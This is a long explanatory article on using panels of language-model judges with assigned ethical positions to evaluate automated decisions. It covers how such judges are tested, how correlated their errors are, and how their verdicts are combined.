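For each of the 21 theories, the prompt lists a few key concepts and the factors a decision must take into account. For classical utilitarianism, the concepts are "greatest good for the greatest number" and "hedonic calculus", and the factors are pleasure, pain and aggregate welfare. For Kantian ethics, the factors are universality, respect for autonomy and moral duty.

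The worked examples show the model what a scenario looks like and how to reason through it step by step before answering. If every judge sees the same examples and the examples favor one theory, they may also bias all the judges toward it.

The scenario states the facts and lists the possible actions. In one of the two tasks, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk in a room with crying and sleeping babies. Entering a baby's square calms a crying baby but wakes a sleeping one. The scenario gives the positions of the robot, the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby, and lists the possible moves as up, down, left and right.

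All five judges read all five cluster descriptions. They differ in one line at the end of the scenario, an instruction to behave as an agent with certain credences. For the consequentialist judge, these are 1.0 for consequentialism and 0.0 for deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. The care judge has 1.0 for care ethics and 0.0 for the rest. The same line could give a mixture, such as 0.6 for consequentialism and 0.4 for deontology, but the model would then weigh the positions inside its answer, where nobody could check the weighing. AMULED instead queries the model separately for each position and combines the answers with a formula.

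Each answer ends with a probability for every action, and the probabilities must sum to 1. If *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that judge *i* gives to action *j*, then for the robot:

*p*(*i*, up) + *p*(*i*, down) + *p*(*i*, left) + *p*(*i*, right) = 1

Requiring each judge's probabilities for the four moves to add up to 1 suits a robot that has to move somewhere, but it loses information that an ethical evaluation may need. A deontological judge would give two moves 0.5 each if it rated both equally permissible and the other two forbidden, but also if it rated only one of them right and could not tell which. A judge also cannot report that all four moves are wrong, because it must still divide the full probability among them.

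The judges also share some instructions, which make them more alike than their labels suggest. The scenario includes an instruction to focus on the "immediate impact of each move", especially on the distance to the milk and on the babies. This is close to an instruction to reason about consequences, and the deontological and virtue judges receive it too. In the driving task, the prompt gives every judge the primary objective of avoiding collisions.

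The credence line makes a difference. As a control, Dubey and colleagues replaced it with "Behave as a moral agent", and a robot trained on the resulting verdicts woke more sleeping babies and calmed fewer crying ones than robots trained on the clusters. In the driving task, where a car can rescue elderly people trapped in traffic, the consequentialist judge produced a car that kept to its lane and rescued fewer people than the other cars did. It is unclear whether a consequentialist should drive this way, since fewer lane changes may mean fewer crashes, but rescues are also good outcomes. A change in behaviour shows that the prompt had an effect, but it may not be the effect the theory calls for.

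In the robot task, GPT-4o-mini sometimes recognised that a sleeping baby lay to the right, explained that waking it would go against its moral goals, and then chose to go right because that was closer to the milk. Going up would have brought it just as close without waking anyone. Dubey and colleagues attribute this failure to weak spatial reasoning, and the larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. A judge's reasons can therefore fit its assigned theory when its verdict does not, so reading the reasons is not enough to show that it follows the theory.

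### Default leanings

An assigned position has to compete with the answers the model would give without one. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) measured these default answers on 640 short dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must choose whom to save. The dilemmas varied the age, gender, fitness, social status and number of the people at risk. The models came from families including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and most answered each dilemma five times.

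The researchers read about 100 answers and listed 16 reasons that models commonly gave. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most dependents, and eight as deontological, such as treating people equally, following the law or saving the vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the reasons in every answer. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own hand labels on a sample (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

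The main measure is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, which runs from −1 to 1. When models reasoned before deciding, the average was 0.052, an almost even split of 53% to 47%. When they decided first and explained afterwards, it was 0.230, or roughly 62% to 38%. Models that reasoned first also favored the larger group more, scoring 0.792 compared with 0.641 for models that decided first, on a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

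Models that decided before giving reasons gave more consequentialist reasons but saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models chose by association and then justified the choice on consequentialist grounds. Across models, reasons given before the choice also correlated more strongly with it than reasons given afterwards. When a panel asks for the verdict first, the theory in a judge's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how the judge decided.

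A model's default position also depends on the case. When the two groups were the same size, every model gave more deontological reasons than when one was larger. Among models that reasoned first, consequentialist reasons made up about 68% of the total in choices between age groups and 43% in choices between genders. If a panel handles many kinds of decisions, a model on it may not start from the same position each time.

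Replacing one model with another can change the starting point too. Five of six models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than their closest ordinary counterparts. After training on human preferences, three of four models became more deontological, while the smallest became more consequentialist. These models are now old, but the differences between them are a good reason to retest each judge whenever its model changes.

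Some of the classifications are debatable. Samway and colleagues count saving the vulnerable as a deontological reason, but AMULED's consequentialist cluster includes prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A prioritarian who favored the pedestrian in Bologna would look like a deontologist on this measure.

### Consistency within a position

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) steered models toward one ethical theory and looked for contradictions between the models' answers. This is closer to giving a judge a normative position than the work of Samway and colleagues, who never told a model which theory to use.

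The study used four scenarios. In the first, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. The others concern library funding, a hospital director who pays for the care of 10 dying children instead of a clinic that would save 50 adults a year, and the dismissal of a remorseful employee. Each scenario had three questions for each of three theories: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each question used the language of its theory, such as "duty" or "virtue", without naming the theory, and ended by asking whether something was morally correct. That made 36 prompts, and three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) gave 108 answers.

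AI agents based on Gemini worked with human annotators to translate each answer into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then compared the three answers to each scenario in pairs. The table counts the pairs they judged to conflict.

| Position | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 (25%) |
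| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 (8%) |

The paper reports averages of 25%, 22% and 14%, but its scores for the individual scenarios give the totals above. Its headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the deontological questions about the mother with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

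The wording of the questions may cause some of these conflicts. In one utilitarian question about the library, funding small rural branches would bring a huge gain to people with no alternative. In another, spreading the money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total use. A consistent utilitarian should answer these differently because the consequences differ. Similarly, one deontological question about the mother presents lying as a breach of the duty to be truthful, and another presents telling the truth as a breach of the duty to protect her. The researchers intended such variants to differ only in framing, but these change the facts or the duty at stake.

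The translation into logic adds another source of error, and some of the contradictions are slight. In the paper's example about the mother, both of Llama's answers describe the matter as complicated. They count as conflicting because one makes moral correctness depend on motives and consequences, and the other on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. Without a measure of how often identical prompts produce conflicts, it is hard to tell how much of the 8% to 25% is failure to hold a position. The study is a reason to test a judge's consistency, but its rates are a poor basis for predicting how a panel will behave.

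### One label, several theories

In the dementia case, honesty and protection are both deontological duties, so a deontologist who ranks honesty first would condemn the lie, and one who ranks protection first would accept it. A short prompt hides this disagreement by reducing each position to a caricature, such as a deontologist who never breaks a rule or a utilitarian who only counts lives.

Longer prompts have a different problem, because they can contain several theories at once. The key principle of AMULED's consequentialist cluster is to maximise overall well-being, but the cluster also lists ethical egoism, which recommends pursuing one's own interest. It also includes classical and rule utilitarianism, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same light change.

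An act utilitarian judges each action by its own results. A rule utilitarian considers an action right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them. As an example with invented figures, suppose the traffic software in Bologna faces 1,000 medium-urgency ambulances a year, and each longer green light gives the patient 2 units of well-being and takes 1 unit from a pedestrian. Suppose also that once these delays become routine, some people stop trusting the signals and cross on red, and the resulting accidents reduce well-being by 1,500 units a year. A single longer green light doesn't change anyone's habits.

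| | This light change | The policy over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | 2 | 2,000 |
| Cost of waiting | −1 | −1,000 |
| Accidents from crossing on red | 0 | −1,500 |
| Total | 1 | −500 |

The act utilitarian judge answers yes, because this light change does more good than harm. The rule utilitarian judge answers no, because a rule of extending the light only for urgent calls would avoid the loss of 500 units.

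Different facts could reverse the two verdicts. If this patient had a sprained wrist and would gain nothing from a faster trip, the act utilitarian would reject the extension. The rule utilitarian might accept it if the software often mistakes urgent calls for medium ones, so that always letting ambulances through saves more lives overall. A prompt that describes the judge only as "utilitarian", or sets consequentialism to 1.0, doesn't specify which version to apply, so the model may switch between them from one case to the next.

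A rule utilitarian judge also needs information missing from the Bologna record: how often the software extends the light, what happens as a result, and which other rules the city could adopt. Without these facts, the judge can only guess at the right-hand column of the table, however well its prompt defines the theory.

Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may oversimplify the theories and that choosing which ones to include is partly subjective. They also note that people usually blend several theories, depending on the context and culture. They defend fixed, separate clusters as a first step that keeps the link between philosophy and computation transparent.

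### Finer subdivisions

A label that covers several theories can be split into narrower ones. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) divides each of three schools into five sub-theories and treats act and rule utilitarianism separately.

| School | Sub-theories |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, preference utilitarianism, negative utilitarianism, ethical egoism |
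| Deontology | Kantian deontology, Ross's prima facie duties, divine command theory, contractualism, rights-based deontology |
| Virtue ethics | Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic virtue ethics, ethics of care |

The scheme was designed to classify cases, and nobody has reported using it to prompt a panel. Aijaz and colleagues collected 450 descriptions of moral situations, 30 for each sub-theory, and trained a program to identify the sub-theory that best fits each one. The program uses the text, features such as the severity of the outcome and the principles upheld, and scores from the language model DeepSeek V3 for how well the case fits each school. It chose the right sub-theory 88.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% when it used the text alone and 6.7% expected from guessing.

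This is some evidence that the finer distinctions can be recognised in how people describe a moral problem, but it is weaker than it looks. When a sub-theory had too few cases from online forums, the researchers had DeepSeek write more from a description of it. A case written to fit a theory is easier to match to it than a real one. The program also gave its first choice a probability above 70% in only about 15% of cases.

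Most of the program's errors were confusions between theories of the same school. It had the most trouble with Aristotelian, Stoic and Confucian virtue ethics and with act and preference utilitarianism, and it never confused divine command theory or Ross's duties with anything else. Separate judges for overlapping sub-theories might therefore add little to a panel, but act and rule utilitarian judges could be worth including on any panel that reviews a policy one decision at a time.

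Subdividing also has drawbacks. Fifteen judges need fifteen prompts, each with its own tests, and a rule utilitarian judge still has to work out which rules to compare. How a scheme groups its theories can also affect the result. Care ethics is one of AMULED's five clusters, so with equal weights it would have a fifth of the influence on the outcome. In the scheme of Aijaz and colleagues, it is one of 15 sub-theories and would have a fifteenth.

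### Checking that a judge follows its position

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it cases in which its position determines the answer. Philosophers who know the theory should write the cases or at least confirm the answers, and any case on which the theory's supporters disagree must be excluded. The examples below compare an act utilitarian judge with one that has an absolute duty not to deceive.

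| Decision | Act utilitarian | Never deceive |
|---|---|---|
| A triage tool gives an anxious patient a false waiting time, which calms the patient and harms nobody | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| The tool gives the true waiting time, knowing that the patient will leave and die, when a false one would have prevented this | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| A traffic controller delays ten people by a minute to save one person ten seconds, with no other effects | Unacceptable | No answer |

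Each judge needs its own set of cases, because a case that is decisive for one theory may be irrelevant to another. The third decision above involves no deception, so it tests only the utilitarian judge. A set should contain about as many acceptable decisions as unacceptable ones, or a model that tends to answer "no" could pass without applying any theory. Famous dilemmas are a poor choice, since a model may have memorized the standard answer.

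The most important test cases are those where the theory disagrees with the model's default answer. To find them, the designer can first run every case with a neutral instruction, like the "moral agent" control in AMULED. Suppose a utilitarian judge is tested on 40 cases, and the model already gives the utilitarian answer in 20 of them under the neutral instruction. With the utilitarian position in its prompt, the judge gets all of those 20 right and 10 of the other 20. Its overall score is 75%, but the prompt produced the required change in only half of the cases where the default answer was not the utilitarian one.

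Averaging scores over the whole panel would hide this kind of failure. If four judges score 95% and the fifth scores 50%, the average is 86%, even though one of the five positions is barely represented. Scoring each judge separately shows which prompt needs rewriting.

Pairs of matched cases can test whether a judge responds to the right facts. Neuman and colleagues recommend changing one theoretically relevant feature at a time. For an act utilitarian, it should make no difference whether someone is pushed or diverted into danger if all the consequences are the same. By this standard, the six models that would pull the lever but not push the person were not reasoning as act utilitarians. This would be a fault in a utilitarian judge, but these models had no assigned position.

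A designer can also remove the theory's name from a judge's explanation and ask an ethicist to identify the theory. Language models might do some of this identification. Migliarini and colleagues had models name the theory that best fitted an action when comparing them with ethicists. But the robot that condemned waking a baby and then woke it would pass this test, so a judge's verdicts should take priority over its explanations.

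Virtue ethics and care ethics are harder to test than act utilitarianism, which gives a definite answer whenever the case states all the consequences. They depend more on judgement and context, and their supporters may agree only about obvious cruelty or neglect, which almost any model would condemn without being told to. A care judge might therefore have no more than ten usable cases. Even if it got all ten right, its true success rate on cases of that kind could plausibly be as low as 74%.

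## How independent the judges are

Even when every judge follows its position, the panel can still fail if all the judges misunderstand the case in the same way. A majority vote corrects a mistake only when most judges avoid it, so the value of extra judges depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be correct as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

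Suppose three judges are each independently right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in 35.2% of cases, which is less often than a single judge.

Now suppose that in 39.1% of cases the judges vote as if they had all copied one judge's answer, and that they vote independently in the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the correlation between any two judges' errors is now 0.391.

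| Judges | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 88.3% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, accuracy stops rising at 88.3%, no matter how many judges the designer adds. Other patterns of shared error would give different figures, even with the same correlation.

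Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is a problem for a panel whose judges hold different normative positions. A utilitarian judge and a deontological judge can each be right about what their theory implies and still reach opposite verdicts. The theorem then gives no reason to think that the majority position is true. It applies more naturally to factual questions within the case, such as whether the pedestrian will still be in the road when the ambulance arrives.

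### The effective number of judges

The *effective number of judges* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the correlated judges on the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have a mean correlation of *r*, it is:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

The formula for the effective number of votes comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for respondents who resemble one another. If each vote has variance *v* and each pair of votes has correlation *r*, the average of *k* votes has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number, *n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

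For four judges with a correlation *r* of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.391) = 4 / 2.173, or about 1.84. It would be 4 if the judges were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, about 2.56 here.

To measure *r*, a designer needs cases with reference answers. The designer scores each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, correlates the scores for each pair of judges, and averages the correlations. Agreement alone isn't enough to measure *r*, because two excellent judges agree nearly all the time by both being right.

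### Nine models with the information of two

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The task was natural language inference. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct.

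| Dataset | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The accuracy predicted for a panel of independent judges accounts for each model's typical mistakes and for some items being harder than others. On MNLI, the main dataset, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between this prediction and the panel's real accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

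When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases, so unanimity was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked.

Choosing models from different companies did not make the judges independent. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of judges almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. More elaborate ways of combining the votes also helped little. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%, and across all the datasets the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

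Some of the "errors" are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the supposedly correct label. But the effective number was only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is also a harder test than a designer's real choice, because without reference answers nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. This helps reconcile the result with earlier work on panels of diverse models. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Pat Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli notes that the study compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one. Other earlier work was less encouraging.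 Baptiste Lefort and colleagues found only a marginal gain from combining models in sentiment analysis, and Elliot Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models, found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

### A panel that beat its members

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, obtained a better result with a similarly low effective number of judges. They created 21 judges by giving each of seven models three prompts. Each judge decided whether a product's description supported, contradicted or left open a claim about the product. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The full panel was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, and the best single judge on 92.1%.

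The labelling method favoured the panel, though. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it without human review, and an expert decided only the remaining 11.1%. In an audit of 400 accepted labels, an expert overturned 12. By the paper's estimate, about 2% of the reference labels are wrong in a way that counts in the panel's favour. Correcting them would lower the panel's score by about two points and might raise the score of any judge that had dissented, so the panel's three-point lead could shrink or disappear.

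In the same data, varying the model family helped more than varying the prompt. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges from different model families. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% on average, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Extra prompts still had some value, since seven families with one prompt each reached 93.2%, two points below the full panel.

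Other studies of panels also report mixed results. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), accuracy on two text-evaluation tasks improved until the panel had between five and eight judges, then levelled off or fell slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that panels were not clearly better than the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings. In the same paper, three strong language models judged 83 cases that a separate decision model had confidently got wrong, and their median answer repeated the mistake in 82.

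Adding copies of one model helps least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy rose from 46.3% with one copy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across panels of identical models, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation were off by less than one.

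### Newer models and mixed panels

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but stronger models may have more mistakes in common with each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. On the general-purpose RewardBench, the three averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

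Five small open models had less correlated errors, at 0.20, but were right only 66% of the time. Adding them to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. This mixed panel reached 91.5% accuracy, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Maximising the effective number of judges may therefore make a panel less accurate.

The effective number can also rise while the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed some reference labels so that errors fell mainly on a subgroup of ten judges. The subgroup's mistakes made the panel look more varied, so the correlation between the judges' votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number implied by it rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But only 79% of the decisions with the strongest majorities were now correct.

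### Measurements on moral questions

Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT, Claude and Grok on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences about safety in chatbot replies. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.60, equivalent to 1.37 effective judges out of three. This test is closer to an ethical evaluation than their general task or the studies by Kohli and by Scarinci and colleagues, none of which involved moral verdicts. However, the judges were comparing replies rather than decisions that affect people.

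In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave each of 500 moral questions from the Hendrycks collection to three human annotators and compared the majority answer with those of several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of the time. They agreed with one another more often, 91.2% of the time on average.

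The paper does not report an error correlation, but its figures allow an estimate because every question had two possible answers. A model differed from the human majority about 11.4% of the time. Two models differed from each other 8.8% of the time, and in each of those cases exactly one of them differed from the majority. Both must therefore have differed from the majority about 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

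This estimate is rough because the paper left unusable answers out of some comparisons. It also assumes that the majority answer among three annotators is correct. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. When all three models disagree with that majority, they may have misread the question, or they may share a moral outlook that differs from the annotators'.

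The models' reasons suggest that they agree partly because they share an outlook. Human annotators and models chose from a list of ten moral principles to explain why an everyday action was wrong. On an overlap scale from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (identical choices), the score was 0.69 among the three frontier models, 0.42 among the annotators, and 0.35 between people and models. In one question about a duty, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model objected that it was morally wrong.

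Models can also disagree a good deal on moral questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older models on Reddit conflicts, and pairs of them gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of cases. These figures are not comparable with the 91.2% because the models had up to five verdicts to choose from and the cases were often ambiguous. The figures also measure agreement rather than shared error. None of these studies assigned the judges different normative positions, and no one has measured the effective number of judges on a panel with assigned positions.

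### Errors of perception and differences of evaluation

A moral verdict depends on how the judge interprets the case and how much weight it gives each feature. A judge makes an error of perception when it overlooks a person, misreads a number or treats a guess as a fact. Judges differ in evaluation when they interpret the case the same way but weigh its features differently.

Judges can disagree because they hold different values or because they perceive the scene differently, but only errors of perception are clearly mistakes. If a utilitarian judge accepts a delay that a care judge rejects, the panel may be working as the designer intended. But if both judges overlook a cyclist waiting behind the pedestrian, their disagreement about the delay won't reveal that error.

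Prompting one model with several moral positions may change how it evaluates a situation without changing how it perceives it. AMULED's five judges, for example, all share the weak spatial reasoning that Dubey and colleagues found in GPT-4o-mini, and a different moral theory is unlikely to improve that. A position could still affect what a judge notices, since a judge prompted with care ethics might look harder for vulnerable people. Kohli mentions persona prompts as one thing that might change the correlation, but did not test them.

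Different models can also misread a text in the same way. In Scarinci and colleagues' data, the description of a wall clock did not mention an alarm. The correct response to the claim that the clock had no alarm was "unknown", but the majority of the panel accepted the claim. Similarly, if the description of a traffic decision does not mention anyone else waiting, a panel could conclude that nobody else was.

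A single effective number of judges mixes differences in position with differences in perception. If judges with opposed positions often return opposite verdicts, their errors against any one reference answer will have a low correlation, and the formula will give a high effective number even if all the judges use one model that has misread the case. Perception therefore needs a separate test. Before asking for a verdict, the designer can ask each judge who is affected, what happens to each person, and which important facts the description leaves out, then check the answers against the system's record. These questions usually have right answers, so the formula can be applied to the judges' errors on them.

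### Crossing models with positions

The published designs make it hard to separate the effects of models and ethical positions. AMULED varies only the position, so it cannot reveal its model's own errors, and the Bologna evaluator varies only the model. Giving each position to a different model, such as utilitarianism to GPT and care ethics to Claude, would not help, because a difference between their verdicts could come from the position or the model.

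A better design would run every position on every model. Three models and three positions would give nine judges. The table shows invented acceptability scores, from 0 to 100, for the longer green light in Bologna.

| | Act utilitarian | Duty to protect | Care ethics | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Model B | 72 | 28 | 35 | 45 |
| Model C | 50 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
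| Position average | 64 | 22 | 29 | 38 |

Every model gives its highest score as a utilitarian and its lowest when it applies the duty to protect, so the disagreement between columns probably comes from the assigned ethical positions. The result should show this disagreement whichever voting rule the panel uses.

The rows show the effect of the models. Model C scores the decision about 20 points lower than the others under all three positions. It may apply the scale more strictly, or its scores may reflect a different reading of the case. Its answers to the factual questions could show which, for instance if only Model C answered that the pedestrian was already on the crossing. If Model C had instead scored 50 under the utilitarian position and matched the others under the other two, the designer should first check how it interprets the utilitarian prompt, and repeat the query in case the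 score was a fluke.

One decision is not enough to evaluate the panel. Over a few hundred decisions, the designer can compare the disagreement rate between judges with the same model but different positions to the rate between judges with the same position but different models. Suppose repeated runs of one judge disagree 5% of the time. If changing the position produces 6% disagreement and changing the model produces 25%, the position prompts have almost no effect and the panel's disagreements mainly reflect differences between models. If changing the position produces 30% and changing the model produces 7%, the positions account for most of the disagreement. High disagreement between positions is useful only if each judge also passes the tests for its own position.

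The crossed design does not provide nine independent readings of the facts. If the assigned position doesn't change how a model interprets the facts, the panel provides at most three independent readings. If the three models' factual errors were as correlated as those of GPT, Claude and Grok on RewardBench, the panel would provide the equivalent of only about 1.4 independent readings.

The table also cannot reveal a mistake that all three models make. If each of them overlooks the cyclist, all nine scores may be too high, and no row or column will stand out. To estimate how often this happens, the designer can add test cases with a known complication, such as a second person mentioned only in passing, and count how many models miss each one. Judges should answer separately in these tests, because a judge that has seen another's answer may repeat its mistake. Comparing the scores with human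 judgements can expose some of the remaining shared errors, provided that the people work from the original record, because people who read only the description that misled the models may also overlook the cyclist.

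## Combining the verdicts

Even when every judge reads the case correctly and follows its position, the panel's result depends on the aggregation rule. With the same scores, one rule can approve a decision that another blocks.

In an invented example, a hospital's triage tool reads patients' pharmacy records without their consent so that it can rank the patients more accurately. Five judges score the acceptability of this decision from 0 to 1. The consequentialist judge gives 0.8, the virtue judge 0.7, and the care and justice judges 0.6 each. The deontological judge gives 0.1, on the grounds that using the records violates the patients' rights.

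| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Four of the five scores are at least 0.5 | Accept, 4 to 1 |
| Mean | 2.8 / 5 | 0.56 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 0.8 |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.1 |
| Veto below 0.2 | One score is below 0.2 | Block |
| Proportional chances | Four of the five votes are for acceptance | 80% chance of acceptance |

### Votes, averages and vetoes

A majority vote turns each score into a yes or a no and accepts the decision if more than half the judges say yes. It is easy to explain, and no judge can gain influence by giving extreme scores. But it gives the care judge's weak yes (0.6) the same weight as the deontological judge's strong no (0.1). The result also depends on the cutoff for a yes. If the designer raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.65, the care and justice judges would change from yes to no, and the panel would reject the decision by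 3 to 2.

A credence-weighted mean uses the strength of each verdict. If *s*(*i*) is the score from judge *i* and *c*(*i*) is the credence in that judge's position, with all the credences adding up to 1, the result is:

mean = *c*(1) *s*(1) + *c*(2) *s*(2) + … + *c*(*k*) *s*(*k*)

With a credence of 20% in each position, the mean is 0.56. The other four judges average 0.675, so if they share the remaining credence equally, the mean drops below 0.5 once the credence in deontology exceeds about 30%. A designer who is unsure whether that credence should be 20% or 40% is therefore unsure whether the panel accepts the decision. The mean's main weakness is that mild approval from several judges can outweigh a grave objection from one. Even if the deontological judge gave a 0, the equal-weight mean would be 0.54.

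Taking the maximum accepts any decision that at least one judge strongly supports. This could suit a panel that looks for any reasonable defence of a decision, but one lenient judge is enough to approve almost everything. Dubey and colleagues describe a version for choosing between actions, which takes the highest belief in each action from any judge and rescales these figures to add up to 1. If the two options are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the highest belief is 0.8 for "acceptable" and 0.9, from the deontological judge, for "unacceptable". The rescaled figure for "acceptable" is 0.8 / 1.7, or 0.47, a narrow rejection.

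Taking the minimum score lets the most critical judge decide the result, and a veto does the same whenever a score falls below a limit. These rules fit the view that some wrongs, such as violating a right, cannot be offset by benefits elsewhere. Their weakness is false alarms, which become more common as judges are added. If each of five judges wrongly vetoed 5% of acceptable decisions, independently of the others, the panel would block 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of them. With 15 judges, it would block 54%. Either panel would block fewer acceptable decisions if its judges tended to make the same mistakes.

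Proportional-chances voting chooses an option by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so a minority position always has some influence. If the lottery were actually run, though, it would block about one in five identical decisions by the triage tool, and the hospital could not justify treating one patient differently from the next.

### Rules from the theory of moral uncertainty

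Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how one person should act under moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the main proposals using the example of choosing dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, and she divides her credence between four views.

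| View | Credence | Permitted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but clams' welfare is negligible | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, curry |

One proposal, called My Favourite Theory, follows the view with the highest credence, so Kira orders the pie. On a panel, this would mean consulting only one judge. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the theories. In another of Newberry and Ord's examples, a person has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version has only 9%, so the person must follow egoism.

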